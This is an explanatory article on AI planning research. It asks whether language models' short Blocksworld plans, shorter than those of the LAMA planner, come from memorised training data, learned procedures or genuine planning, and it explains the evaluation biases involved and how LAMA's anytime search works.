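# When language models produce shorter plans than classical planners: generalisable planning or memorised training data

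## Planning problems, plan length and what a model could have memorised

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. The usual tool is a planner, a program that searches for a solution to a formally described problem. In the early 2020s researchers began giving the same problems to large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The first results were poor, but by 2026 the best models had caught up with planners. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) generated 360 new problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the strongest planner solved 234.

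In some tests, the models' solutions are also shorter than those of a planner designed to repeatedly shorten its solutions, and researchers disagree about why. The models may have worked the solutions out, or their training text may have contained the solutions or a method for finding them.

### A problem with four blocks

Much of this research uses Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table, one block at a time. A block is clear when no other block lies on it and the hand is not holding it. The hand has four actions.

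| Action | Conditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | x is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds x |
| put-down x | the hand holds x | x is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| unstack x from y | x is on y and clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds x; y is clear |
| stack x on y | the hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y and clear; y is no longer clear; the hand is empty |

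*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2023), a collection of planning tests for language models, includes a small problem about stacking blocks. The yellow block is on the orange one, and the red block is on the blue one. The orange and blue blocks are on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, answered with six actions, though four are enough.

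| Step | GPT-4's plan | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack yellow from orange | unstack yellow from orange |
| 2 | put-down yellow | put-down yellow |
| 3 | unstack red from blue | pick-up orange |
| 4 | put-down red | stack orange on red |
| 5 | pick-up orange | |
| 6 | stack orange on red | |

Both plans work. GPT-4's third and fourth steps are unnecessary, since red was clear from the start and the goal doesn't specify what red stands on. Any plan needs at least four actions, because the hand has to take yellow off orange, let go of it, pick up orange and put it on red.

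*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) defines these ideas formally. A planning task Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩ consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function γ, an initial state s₀ and a set of goal states G. Taking action a in state s produces the state γ(s, a). An action is applicable in s if its conditions hold there; otherwise γ(s, a) is undefined. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T, and running it produces the states s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t). The plan is valid if every action is applicable when its turn comes and the last state, s_T, belongs to G. Its length is T. An optimal plan is a valid plan of length L\*(Π), the shortest length of any valid plan for the task. Some tasks assign different costs to different actions, and a plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs. In standard Blocksworld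 every action costs one, so a plan's cost equals its length.

With four blocks, S contains 125 states, 73 with the hand empty and 52 with the hand holding a block. With ten blocks, there are nearly 59 million states with the hand empty alone.

Researchers write such tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, as two files. The domain file defines the kinds of object, the facts that can hold of them and the actions. The instance file gives the particular objects, their initial state and the goal. The table of four actions is in effect the Blocksworld domain, and the coloured blocks make up one instance of it. Giving the same blocks another goal would create a new instance, but adding a second hand would create a new domain. A model can know a domain thoroughly without having seen a particular instance of it.

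Plans can be checked mechanically, and the standard program for this is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox (*VAL*, 2004) first built it to check several thousand plans from the third International Planning Competition, a recurring contest between planners. VAL goes through the actions in order, checks that each one's conditions hold in the state reached so far, and then checks whether the final state meets the goal. If GPT-4 had left out "put-down yellow", its plan would have failed at the next action because the hand would still have been full. VAL identifies the first action whose conditions fail, and *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) uses this to correct models step by step. A plan can also run to the end without reaching the goal. For example, if the hand puts yellow on red, then lifts orange and puts it on yellow, every action's conditions are met, but orange ends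 up on the wrong block.

VAL accepts the six-action plan and the four-action plan alike. Finding out whether a valid plan is also optimal takes a separate computation.

### Optimal, satisficing and anytime planners

An optimal planner returns a plan only when it has proved that no shorter one exists. A common method is A\*, a search that always continues from the state with the lowest sum of the number of actions taken so far and an estimate of the number still needed. If the estimate never exceeds the true number, the plan A\* returns is a shortest one. LM-Cut is a widely used estimate of this kind. However, proving that a plan is shortest can take a lot of computation. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave A\* with LM-Cut 60 seconds for each of their Blocksworld instances, many of them very large, and it finished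 none.

A satisficing planner accepts any valid plan. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010) describes the best known, LAMA, which won the competition's satisficing track in 2008. Researchers run it either as lama-first, which stops at the first valid plan, or as seq-sat-lama-2011, an anytime planner that finds a first plan quickly and uses the remaining time to look for shorter ones. Richter and Westphal explain that LAMA continues until it has exhausted the possibilities or is interrupted. If it exhausts them, its last plan is the best possible, but if time runs out first, that plan is only the shortest found so far. On the four-block instance, an anytime planner might return the six-action plan and then replace it with the four-action one, while A\* with LM-Cut would return only a four-action plan.

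The competition has separate tracks for these aims. *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) describes an Optimal, a Satisficing and an Agile track, the last of which rewards speed. A common way to grade a valid plan is to divide the optimal length by the plan's length, so GPT-4's six-action plan scores 4/6, or 0.67. When nobody knows the optimal length, organisers use the best plan that any program has found, which makes a high score less meaningful.

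A system that solves only easy instances will have a short average plan length, so a fair comparison uses the co-solved set, the instances that every system solved. A long plan is also not necessarily hard to find. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues give the example of Gripper, a domain in which a robot with two grippers carries balls. Its optimal plans in their benchmark reach 29 actions but repeat one simple pattern, whereas Blocksworld tasks with optimal plans of 4 to 14 actions involve subgoals that interfere with each other.

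### How researchers ask a language model for a plan

Language models receive the task as text, and the wording varies between experiments. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, put the full domain and problem into a single prompt to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model of 2025. If the returned plan was invalid, they asked again from scratch, without telling the model what had gone wrong, until 180 seconds had passed. Corrêa and colleagues allow one attempt. Their prompt contains the two PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Bohnet and colleagues include one Blocksworld example with an optimal plan. PlanBench uses everyday English and has a separate test in which the prompt gives each action a cost and the model must find the lowest-cost plan.

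These differences matter for plan length. An optimal plan in the prompt hints at what a good answer looks like, and an instruction to minimise cost is more explicit. Short plans are harder to explain when the model has had neither.

The input is also less convenient than a picture of blocks. In PDDL, a tower is a set of separate facts, such as "(on b7 b4)" and "(on b4 b2)", and Bohnet and colleagues scatter these among facts about other towers. The model has to work out where each block is before it can produce a sensible plan.

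Many recent models write out working before they answer. This lets them try out actions, keep track of the state and abandon a bad start before committing to the first action of a plan. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the tokens in this working are called reasoning tokens. Corrêa and colleagues report that when meaningless names replaced the usual ones in tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more reasoning tokens and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536.

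Older models can also do better when the prompt asks them to write out their reasoning. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, GPT-4o, released in 2024, solved 57.5% of 40 solvable tasks when asked directly for a plan and 77.5% when first told to think step by step. With so few tasks, the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Three places a plan could come from

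In March 2026, Göbel and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 produced valid Blocksworld plans that were shorter than those an anytime planner found for the same instances. They suggested "training-data recall rather than generalisable planning" as the explanation. The suspicion is reasonable, because Blocksworld appears in many papers and online resources. Researchers speak of contamination when a model's training data contain the test problems, their solutions or close variants of either.

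It has long been hard to tell recall from planning in people, too. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) gives the example of the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it may have had to think, but a right answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. Kambhampati concluded from models up to GPT-4 that language models do no planning and only "approximate retrieval", piecing together likely continuations from what they have absorbed. He divides planning into having the relevant knowledge and assembling it into a plan that can be carried out. He counts both past plans and standard recipes as knowledge, but separating them gives three possible explanations for a short plan: the model recalled a past plan, applied a standard recipe, or assembled the plan itself.

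Plan recall means reproducing a memorised plan for an instance in the training data, or for a very similar one. Procedure recall means applying a solution method for the domain, learned from the training data, to an instance that was not in that data. Planning from the description means working out a plan from the stated actions and goal, without a memorised plan or method for that domain.

A model could reach the same plan for the four-block instance in three ways. PlanBench has been public for years, so a model of 2026 may have memorised the four actions. It may instead have learned a rule from textbooks or code, such as clearing whatever lies on top of the blocks you need and then building from the bottom up. This rule gives the same four actions. So does working from the conditions, since the hand can lift orange only when orange is clear, and yellow is in the way. A cruder rule, to take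 every tower apart and then build, gives exactly GPT-4's six actions. Corrêa and colleagues often saw Gemini 3.1 Pro adopt the cruder rule in its Blocksworld reasoning. One short plan therefore cannot show whether the model used memory, a learned rule or reasoning from the conditions, and distinguishing them requires changing the test.

The simplest change is to generate a new instance in a familiar domain. Another is to obfuscate the task by replacing its names with meaningless ones, so that "unstack" might become a random string, while keeping its structure. The most drastic change is to invent a new domain.

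| | Public instance | Fresh instance | Renamed domain | Invented domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan recall | Valid plan, as short as the stored one | Failure, unless the training data held a near-copy | Failure, unless the model traces the new names back to a stored instance | Failure |
| Procedure recall | Valid plan, with a length that depends on the procedure | As on public instances of the same size | Success only if the model recognises the domain | Failure, unless a procedure from another domain happens to fit |
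| Planning from the description | Valid plan, with a length that depends on how well the model looks for short ones | As on public instances of the same size | Success, perhaps with more effort | Success, as in familiar domains of the same difficulty |

Fresh instances are a good test for plan recall if they are large enough. Five blocks can be arranged in 501 ways, which gives about 250,000 pairs of start and goal, or fewer if the blocks' names do not matter. Training data could cover a good share of those pairs, and Corrêa and colleagues note that the Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench have at most five blocks. Ten blocks allow more than three quadrillion pairs. Corrêa and colleagues' own instances have up to 477 blocks, and at that size a model could not have memorised a plan for a random instance. However, fresh instances do not help distinguish procedure recall from planning based on the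 description.

Renaming can separate planning from recall, but less cleanly than the table suggests. A model that plans from the description may still rely on the ordinary meaning of words like "stack" and "table", so a lower score after renaming does not prove recall. A good score does not rule out recall either, because a model may recognise Blocksworld from its structure alone and apply the procedure it knows.

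Both kinds of recall are least likely to help in an invented domain. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote two, one about assigning traffic to servers and one about placing patients in hospital beds. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and their smaller versions did not do systematically worse on these than on three classical domains. This is only limited evidence against recall, because nobody can match the difficulty of two domains exactly, and moving patients between beds somewhat resembles moving parcels between cities.

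What a model has memorised can also be generalisable. According to the International Planning Competition's *IPC 2023* page, the organisers of the 2023 track for planners that learn used domain-specific strategies to produce a plan for every instance. Such a strategy need not contain any stored plans. It can solve any number of instances in its domain but is useless in other domains. A language model that had memorised such a strategy from its training data could use it to solve new instances in that domain.

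There is evidence that models learn procedures from their training data, but it comes from arithmetic and algebra, not planning. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million training documents influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it was elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Documents that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others, and many of the most influential showed how to do the calculation in formulas or code.

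Ruis and colleagues call this a "generalisable strategy" and contrast it with retrieval. In Blocksworld, the same behaviour would be procedure recall. This fits neither side of the contrast that Göbel and colleagues draw, because it depends on the training data but would still work for every new arrangement of blocks.

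## The experiment in which language-model plans were shorter

The suspicion that Claude Haiku 4.5 was recalling its Blocksworld plans arose from an experiment by Göbel and colleagues, which tested whether a language model plans better when it can carry out actions one at a time and see the result of each. They ran four systems once on each of 102 Blocksworld instances from the International Planning Competition, with a limit of 180 seconds per instance.

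Two of the systems were lama-first and seq-sat-lama-2011, the quick and anytime versions of LAMA, which run inside a planning program called Fast Downward. The other two used Claude Haiku 4.5. In the direct approach, the model wrote complete plans until one was valid or the time ran out. In the step-by-step approach, it chose one action at a time in a simulator called PyPDDLEngine. According to Glama's *pypddlengine*, a catalogue page for this software, a model can ask which actions are possible, carry one out, inspect the current state, review its earlier actions or return to the start. After each action, the simulator reports whether the action worked, what the new state is and whether the goal has been reached.

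### Success rates and plan lengths

| System | Instances solved, of 102 | Mean plan length on the 49 co-solved instances | Difficulty groups with shorter / equal / longer plans than the anytime planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| lama-first | 87 (85.3%) | about 97 | |
| seq-sat-lama-2011 (anytime) | 87 (85.3%) | about 58 | |
| Haiku 4.5, direct | 65 (63.7%) | about 51 | 4 / 1 / 2 |
| Haiku 4.5, step by step | 68 (66.7%) | about 55 | 4 / 0 / 3 |

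The planners solved far more instances than the model. They failed on the same 15, and the model solved five of those, either by answering directly or by acting step by step. It solved three more instances overall when acting step by step than when answering directly, but used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution.

The model did better than the classical planners on plan length. On the 49 instances that all four systems solved, its direct plans were on average about 12% shorter than the anytime planner's, and its step-by-step plans were about 5% shorter. Both kinds of plan were more than 40% shorter than lama-first's.

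This advantage is less consistent than the averages suggest. Göbel and colleagues sort the co-solved instances into seven groups by difficulty, and the direct plans were shorter than the anytime planner's in only four of them. The planner's plans were shorter in two. One of these, the group labelled 70–80, has just three co-solved instances, and all four systems produced plans of almost the same length there. In the other, 20–30, the planner's plans averaged 36.2 actions and the direct plans 40.4. Four groups against two is weak evidence of a general pattern, because a model with no real advantage would still come out ahead in at least four of six groups about a third of the time. Each instance was also run only once, so we don't know how much the plan lengths vary between runs.

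### What the co-solved instances leave out

Restricting the comparison to the 49 co-solved instances lowers the anytime planner's average plan length to 58 actions, from about 127 over all 87 instances it solved.

The 38 instances that drop out are very different from the ones that remain. The planner's plans for them averaged about 215 actions. The planner solved all 38, so they drop out only because at least one of the model's two approaches failed on each. The comparison therefore covers the easier part of the benchmark, where the model did well, and doesn't show how long the model's plans would be on the harder instances.

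A subtler bias remains even among instances of the same size. Suppose the anytime planner finds a 44-action plan for each of two instances. The model solves one in 40 actions, but on the other it starts a 60-action plan, gets a block's position wrong and fails. Only the first instance enters the co-solved set, so the model's plans look shorter, at 40 actions against 44, although the plans it was attempting averaged 50. This bias doesn't favour the planner, because its search applies only actions whose conditions hold, so even its inefficient plans are valid and count.

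The size of this effect in the experiment is unknown. It would be small if the model's failures were unrelated to how roundabout its plans were. Göbel and colleagues could have lost fewer instances by comparing the systems in pairs. The direct approach solved 65 instances. The planners failed on only two of these, so the direct approach and the anytime planner both solved the other 63. Fourteen of those 63 are missing from the comparison only because the step-by-step approach failed on them.

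### What retrying does to the sample

The direct approach could retry each instance for up to 180 seconds. The median number of attempts was 2 on the instances it solved and 15 on those it failed to solve. The 63.7% success rate therefore includes plans found after retries, and the share of first answers that were valid must have been a good deal lower. Even an unreliable model can reach a high success rate with enough retries. A model with a one-in-five chance of writing a valid plan would succeed at least once in 15 independent attempts about 96% of the time.

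This is a fair way to run a contest, since the planners also had 180 seconds, but it affects what the plan lengths mean. Checking for validity can favour short plans, because every additional action is another opportunity for a mistake. If the model gets each action wrong 1% of the time, a plan of 50 actions is valid about 61% of the time and a plan of 100 actions about 37%. If the model was equally likely to attempt either, its attempts would average 75 actions, but its accepted plans would average only 69. Checking could also favour long plans. Taking every tower apart before building gives long plans but is easy to follow, so a model might make fewer mistakes with it than with a cleverer method.

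Retrying doesn't increase this bias on any one instance, since the first valid plan from independent attempts is no shorter on average than any other valid plan. But it does add instances on which the model usually fails, where the filter matters most. The approach also stops at its first valid plan. If it had continued until the time ran out and kept the shortest plan, it would have been a crude anytime planner, and its plans would have been the same length or shorter.

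Fifteen attempts in 180 seconds leaves about 12 seconds for each, which is too little for a long written search before every answer. This is some evidence that the model used a memorised plan or a familiar procedure. But the median was 2 attempts, so the first attempt failed on at least half of the solved instances. If the model had memorised the plans word for word, it should have got more of them right the first time.

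### The argument for recall

Göbel and colleagues note that the model's plans were mostly as short as the anytime planner's or shorter, even though the planner is built to shorten its plans and the model has no such mechanism. They accept that the planner may have had too little time to improve its plans on the harder instances, but doubt that this fully explains the result.

The model's step-by-step plans were about as long as its direct ones, even though in the step-by-step approach it received the result of every action and could start again. The paper argues that this should have helped a model that reasoned its way towards better plans. It interprets the results as a "binary competence profile", in which the model either produces a near-optimal plan or fails, with or without feedback. A moderately skilled person, by contrast, would often find a valid but clumsy plan and improve it with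 effort.

Memorisation would explain this profile, and there was plenty of material to memorise because Blocksworld is one of the most thoroughly documented planning domains. Göbel and colleagues add that earlier models' success in Blocksworld fell almost to zero when researchers renamed the actions. They conclude that the model may have been recalling "near-optimal solution patterns" rather than deriving its plans by search.

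The argument is reasonable as a hypothesis, which is how they present it. Most of its steps are weaker than they look, though.

### How close the plans were to optimal

Nobody computed the optimal lengths for this experiment, so "near-optimal" is based on the comparison with the anytime planner. If that planner's plans for large instances were still much longer than optimal after 180 seconds, a fairly ordinary method could find shorter ones. A system that rarely includes unnecessary actions also doesn't need a mechanism for shortening plans. In the four-block example, moving only the blocks that are in the way produces the four-action plan immediately, with nothing to shorten.

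In one group, 20–30, the published averages show that the model's plans were not optimal. The planner's plans for this group were valid and averaged 36.2 actions, so the shortest possible plans average at most 36.2. The model's direct plans averaged 40.4 actions, which is at least 11% too long, or about two unnecessary moves per instance, since moving a block takes two actions. Göbel and colleagues expected a reasoner to produce valid but imperfect plans like these, but did not think they had found any.

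For small instances, the optimum is easy to obtain. *Added IPC 2000 Blocks World example instances*, an entry in a public code repository, gives the length and number of the shortest plans for three instances from the 2000 competition. The four-block instance has one shortest plan, of 6 actions; the five-block instance has two, of 10 actions; and the eight-block instance has 60, of 20 actions. Checking whether a model reproduces a published plan may therefore be a better test of recall than plan length, provided the instance has many shortest plans. Any optimal solution to the four-block instance must be the same plan, so a match with a published solution is not evidence of recall. If a model kept producing the one published plan out of 60 equally short ones, that would be much harder to explain without memory.

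### Why feedback might not shorten a plan

Göbel and colleagues weaken their own inference when they discuss the success rates. They ask why acting step by step helped so little, when programs that write code improve greatly by running tests. They answer that a failed test points to a specific fault, whereas the simulator only shows that an action was possible, not how far away the goal is or whether the last few actions were useful. That seems right, but it also explains why the plans didn't get shorter. Even a system that was really reasoning couldn't have learned from this feedback that its plan was too long, and it would have had no reason to look for a shorter one after reaching the goal.

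Acting one step at a time can make plans longer, because an unnecessary action remains part of the plan unless the model starts again, while a model that writes a whole plan can first consider where it is going. Consistent with this, the step-by-step plans were not shorter than the direct ones in any of the seven groups, and in group 50–60 they were 25% longer. That gap is hard to explain by plan recall in particular, because a model reproducing the same memorised plan would produce the same length in both approaches.

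Acting in a simulator also failed to help in domains that a model is unlikely to have memorised. In the experiments by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, GPT-4o's best success rate was about half as high when it acted in a simulator as when it planned in advance. Averaged over their four models, success fell from 55.7% to 34.4% in their invented domain about servers and from 27.6% to 11.5% in the one about hospital beds. Their simulator was harsher, since a single impossible action ended the attempt. But they prove that a model in this simulator could always have matched its result from planning in advance by reading the task, planning as before and then carrying out the plan. They suspect that the models committed to single actions before they had a complete plan, which would explain the drop without involving recall.

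### Whether success was all or nothing

If the model either had a solution or didn't, its two approaches should have solved nearly the same instances. Göbel and colleagues report enough counts, for the co-solved instances and for the 15 hardest ones, to calculate the overlap.

| | Step by step: solved | Step by step: failed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: solved | 50 | 15 |
| Direct: failed | 18 | 19 |

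On 33 of the 102 instances, one approach succeeded and the other failed. The two approaches had 50 solved instances in common, compared with about 43 expected for two unrelated systems with the same success rates. Some of that modest excess is expected because small instances are easier for any system. It is also hard to maintain that neither approach recovers a solution the model doesn't have, since acting step by step solved 18 of the 37 instances on which the direct approach had failed.

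Some of the disagreement may come from the time limit. The step-by-step approach needs a separate exchange with the simulator for every action, so it could run out of time even when the model was able to produce a correct plan. This can't account for the 18 instances that only the step-by-step approach solved. Chance probably explains some of those, since a second run of the direct approach might have solved a few. The table also gives little evidence that one approach has a higher success rate than the other. With 33 disagreements, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 15 would occur by chance nearly three times in four.

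Individual cases suggest the same conclusion. In six instances the step-by-step approach ended early because the model labelled the problem unsolvable, and in four of these the direct approach found a valid plan. On instance 101, the step-by-step approach produced a valid plan of 186 actions in about two minutes, while both planners and the direct approach ran out of time. If the model had memorised that plan, it is odd that the direct approach never produced it. Göbel and colleagues treat this instance as an outlier, and a single case is weak evidence.

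The tendency to find a very short plan or none at all is not limited to familiar domains either. Of the successful offline plans that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues collected, 83% were optimal, judged here against known optimal lengths. That figure pools five domains, including the two invented ones, and many of the tasks were small. A task that needs only two or three actions leaves little room for a valid plan that is slightly too long. There was still some middle ground between an optimal plan and none. The successful plans scored 0.95 on average, where an optimal plan scores 1, which implies that the 17% that were not optimal scored only about 0.7 and were typically some 40% too long.

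### A well-documented domain

Some of the Blocksworld plans that the model could have memorised were long. *Add benchmark result*, an entry in another public repository, contains a complete plan for blocks-40-0, a 40-block instance from the 2000 competition. The plan has 238 actions, and a planner called Madagascar took more than two minutes to find it. At one point the hand lifts the same block and puts it straight back three times in a row. Even taking every tower apart and then rebuilding needs at most 156 actions for 40 blocks, because at most 39 blocks have to come down and at most 39 have to go up, at two actions each. A model that recited this plan would do badly in a comparison of lengths. Shorter plans for the same instance may well have been published, so this doesn't rule out plan recall, but a model that remembered a plan would not necessarily remember a short one.

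The renaming results concern other models and mostly very small problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), for example, used 600 instances with three to five blocks and renamed versions of them. Göbel and colleagues didn't test Claude Haiku 4.5 on renamed problems, so they can't tell whether its success, or the length of its plans, depended on the familiar names.

The phrase "solution patterns" could also refer to plan recall or procedure recall. The results fit plan recall poorly because some first attempts failed, plan lengths differed between the two approaches, and plans in group 20–30 included unnecessary moves. They fit procedure recall much better, since a model applying a learned procedure could make a mistake on one attempt and succeed on the next, and its plans would be fairly short without always being optimal. But planning from the description could produce the same results,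 so this experiment can't distinguish between planning and procedure recall.

### The study's limits and later work

Göbel and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They tested one small model and note that larger ones may behave differently. They ran each instance only once, so they did not measure how much the results vary between runs. Most importantly, they write that the recall explanation "cannot be confirmed without controlled experiments varying domain familiarity", and propose testing models on domains that are more and less common in training data. They also suggest adding the estimated distance to the goal to the simulator's feedback, to see whether the model can use better information.

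In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues published the experiments that come closest to a follow-up. They cited the earlier study and, in their three classical domains, replaced object names with random strings to make recall less likely. They left action names unchanged and acknowledged that familiarity may still help the models. They tested older models that were not trained for long reasoning, and they didn't include Claude Haiku 4.5 or compare plan lengths with an anytime planner's. They found that when such models succeed, their plans are often optimal, but this doesn't explain why Haiku's plans were shorter than LAMA's.

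## How an anytime planner shortens its plans, and why they can stay long

Göbel and colleagues included the anytime planner to provide a "near-optimised" length for judging the model's plans. It may not provide one, because its searches rely on estimates that usually help but guarantee nothing about the plan it has when time runs out.

### How LAMA estimates the distance to the goal

LAMA starts from the initial state and expands one state after another. Expanding a state means generating every state that a single action can reach from it. There are far too many states to expand them all, so LAMA estimates how many actions it would take to reach the goal from each state and expands the most promising states first. Such an estimate is called a heuristic, written h, and Richter and Westphal combine two of them.

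The first heuristic counts landmarks, which are facts that must hold at some point in every plan. LAMA finds them by working backwards from the goal. In the four-block task, the goal is to have orange on red, which only a stack action can achieve. Stacking orange requires the hand to hold it, and lifting orange requires it to be clear. Three landmarks are therefore missing at the start: orange is clear, the hand holds orange, and orange is on red. LAMA counts the missing landmarks, plus any that it has reached and lost but will need again.

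The second heuristic solves a relaxed version of the task in which actions never undo anything. After the hand lifts yellow, it still counts as empty, so it can pick up orange straight away. The relaxed plan takes three actions: lift yellow, pick up orange and stack it on red. A real plan needs a fourth action to put yellow down.

Both heuristics also mark some actions as preferred, such as those that would reach the next landmark. LAMA keeps extra queues for the states that preferred actions lead to. Whenever it finds a state with a better estimate than any before, it takes the next 1,000 states from these queues. To save time, LAMA estimates a state only when expanding it, and until then queues it under the estimate of the state it came from. Computing estimates took 80% of the computing time in the planning experiments in *The Joy of Forgetting* (Richter, Thayer and Ruml, 2010).

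### From the first plan to shorter ones

LAMA's first search is greedy. It always expands the state with the lowest h, however many actions it took to get there. Lama-first stops when this search finds a plan. The anytime version goes on to a method called weighted A\*, which expands the state with the lowest value of

f = g + w·h

Here g is the cost of the best path found so far to the state, which in Blocksworld is the number of actions taken, and w is a weight of at least 1. Suppose one state took 4 actions to reach and has an estimate of 10, while another took 12 actions and has an estimate of 5. With w = 5, their values are 54 and 37, so the search continues from the second state, which seems closer to the goal. With w = 1, the values are 14 and 17, so the search continues from the first, which seems likely to lead to a shorter plan. Lowering the weight therefore makes the search favour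 short plans over finding one quickly.

*LAMA 2008 and 2011* (Richter, Westphal and Helmert, 2011) describes the version that Göbel and colleagues used. That version runs a greedy search first, then weighted A\* searches with decreasing weights. The exact settings appear in a 2014 message in the developers' issue tracker, under *FF/LM synergy is (at least sometimes) much slower* (malte, 2010). When every action costs one, the weights are 5, 3, 2 and 1, and the planner repeats the last search while time remains. Each search ignores any state that costs as much to reach as the best plan so far, so every new plan is shorter than the last.

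After each new plan, LAMA also restarts from the initial state. If it continued instead, the queue would be full of states near the end of the plan it had just found. Their estimates are low because they are close to the goal, so the search would keep adjusting the plan's ending and leave a bad beginning in place. *The Joy of Forgetting* (Richter, Thayer and Ruml, 2009), a set of slides, illustrates this with a large Gripper task whose first plan had 165 actions. Continued search shortened the plan to 163 actions and then 161, changing nothing before the 145th action. With restarts, the search changed the plan from its first action and shortened it to 125.

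The slides also follow one Blocksworld task, 11-2, over time.

| | 1st plan | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With restarts | 72 | 50 | 46 | 36 | 34 |
| Continued search | 72 | 68 | 46 | 38 | 34 |

The planner's first plan was more than twice as long as its last, which it found well under two minutes later. The result of a comparison with this planner could therefore depend heavily on when someone stopped it.

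### Why the weights give no guarantee

If h is admissible, meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining cost, weighted A\* guarantees a plan that costs at most w·C\*, where C\* is the cost of an optimal plan. LAMA doesn't have this guarantee. Until the search ends, the queue contains a state on an optimal plan, reached with the lowest possible g. Its g and its true remaining cost add up to C\*, so its f is at most w·C\*. Since the search always takes the lowest f, it can't accept a plan that costs more than w·C\* while that state is waiting. With w = 2, the plan is at most twice as long as necessary, and with w = 1 it is optimal.

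LAMA's heuristics can be too high, so this argument doesn't apply to LAMA. One action can reach several landmarks at once, so counting landmarks can overstate the number of actions left. LAMA also builds its relaxed plans by a quick method that doesn't always find the shortest one. So even with w = 1, the first plan that LAMA's search finds may not be optimal.

The same problem limits how much of the search LAMA can skip. Suppose its best plan has 50 actions. It then reaches a state after 30 actions and estimates that the goal is 25 more away. If the estimate were admissible, LAMA could discard the state, because any plan through it would need at least 55 actions. But the estimate might be too high, so LAMA has to keep the state. When the heuristic is not admissible, the pseudo-code in *The Joy of Forgetting* uses only g, which is 30 here, to decide whether to discard a state.

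Some planners use both kinds of estimate. In *Finding Acceptable Solutions Faster Using Inadmissible Information*, Thayer and Ruml (2010) use an inadmissible estimate to order the search and an admissible one to guarantee the quality of the result. Such a planner would be a more informative reference, because each plan would come with a limit on how much longer it could be than the shortest one.

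### A wrong turn with six blocks

Ignoring what actions undo can lengthen a plan, as a small Blocksworld case shows. Block C is on A, and F is on D. A, B, D and E are on the table. The goal is to have A on B, B on C and D on E. Five blocks have to move (all except E), and each move takes two actions, so a plan needs at least 10 actions. Ten are enough if C comes off A before B goes onto C.

Now consider a greedy search that uses only the length of the shortest relaxed plan as its estimate.

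| State | Estimate | Actions really needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 10 |
| After unstack C from A | 8 | 9 |
| After unstack F from D | 8 | 9 |
| After pick-up E | 9 | 11 |
| After pick-up B | 7 | 11 |
| After pick-up B and stack B on C | 7 | 12 |

Picking up B looks best, although it's one of the two first actions that lead away from the goal. The search then puts B on C, which buries A under two blocks. B has to come off again before C can move, but the estimate leaves out the work of putting it back, because in the relaxed task B still counts as being on C after the hand takes it off.

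Next, the search moves F and D, which brings the estimate down to 4. It has to take B off C only after that. It never goes back to the better first actions, because their estimate of 8 is higher than any other estimate on the way to the goal. The resulting plan has at least 14 actions, when 10 would be enough.

LAMA has some protection against this mistake. It puts the landmarks it finds in a sensible order, and one of its rules delays a fact that the planner would have to undo to reach another landmark. Here, that rule puts uncovering A before putting B on C, so the landmark count gives no credit for stacking B too early. Richter and Westphal's results on 35 Blocksworld tasks suggest that this helps. They used a measure that gives 1 point to the best plan any of the compared planners found for a task. With landmarks, the first plans scored 22 out of 35, which corresponds to plans roughly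 60% longer than the best ones. Without landmarks, they scored 17, which corresponds to plans about twice as long as the best ones. After 30 minutes of further searching, the scores were 33 with landmarks and 34 without, so the later searches removed most of the excess length either way.

### Ties between states, and lack of time

The later searches don't always get that far. As the weight falls, LAMA has to consider many more states, and large groups of them look equally good. Suppose ten loose blocks each have to go onto a different block, and the order doesn't matter. Any combination of the ten moves may be complete, which gives 1,024 states with the hand empty. Each move adds two to g and takes two off h, so with w = 1 all of these states have the same f. If the estimate is even one action too low because of a difficulty elsewhere in the task, the search may have to expand all 1,024 states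 before it considers a longer plan, or over a million if there are twenty such moves.

LAMA ranks a state by its parent's estimate, which adds to the ties because all the states reached from one parent enter the queue with the same h. Richter and Westphal describe a similar problem in a domain about lifts. Filling the last place in a lift is often right, but it doesn't improve the estimate if other passengers need the same lift, because it takes the free place they need. The planner then tries every possible group of passengers in every available lift.

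Extra time beyond three minutes helped LAMA only slightly in Richter and Westphal's tests on 270 tasks from the 2008 competition. It scored 183 points after 18 seconds, 218 after three minutes and 227 after 30 minutes, so the last tenfold increase in time improved the score by only 4%. Three minutes is also the limit that Göbel and colleagues used. However, none of the nine domains was Blocksworld, and the score penalises unsolved tasks as well as long plans.

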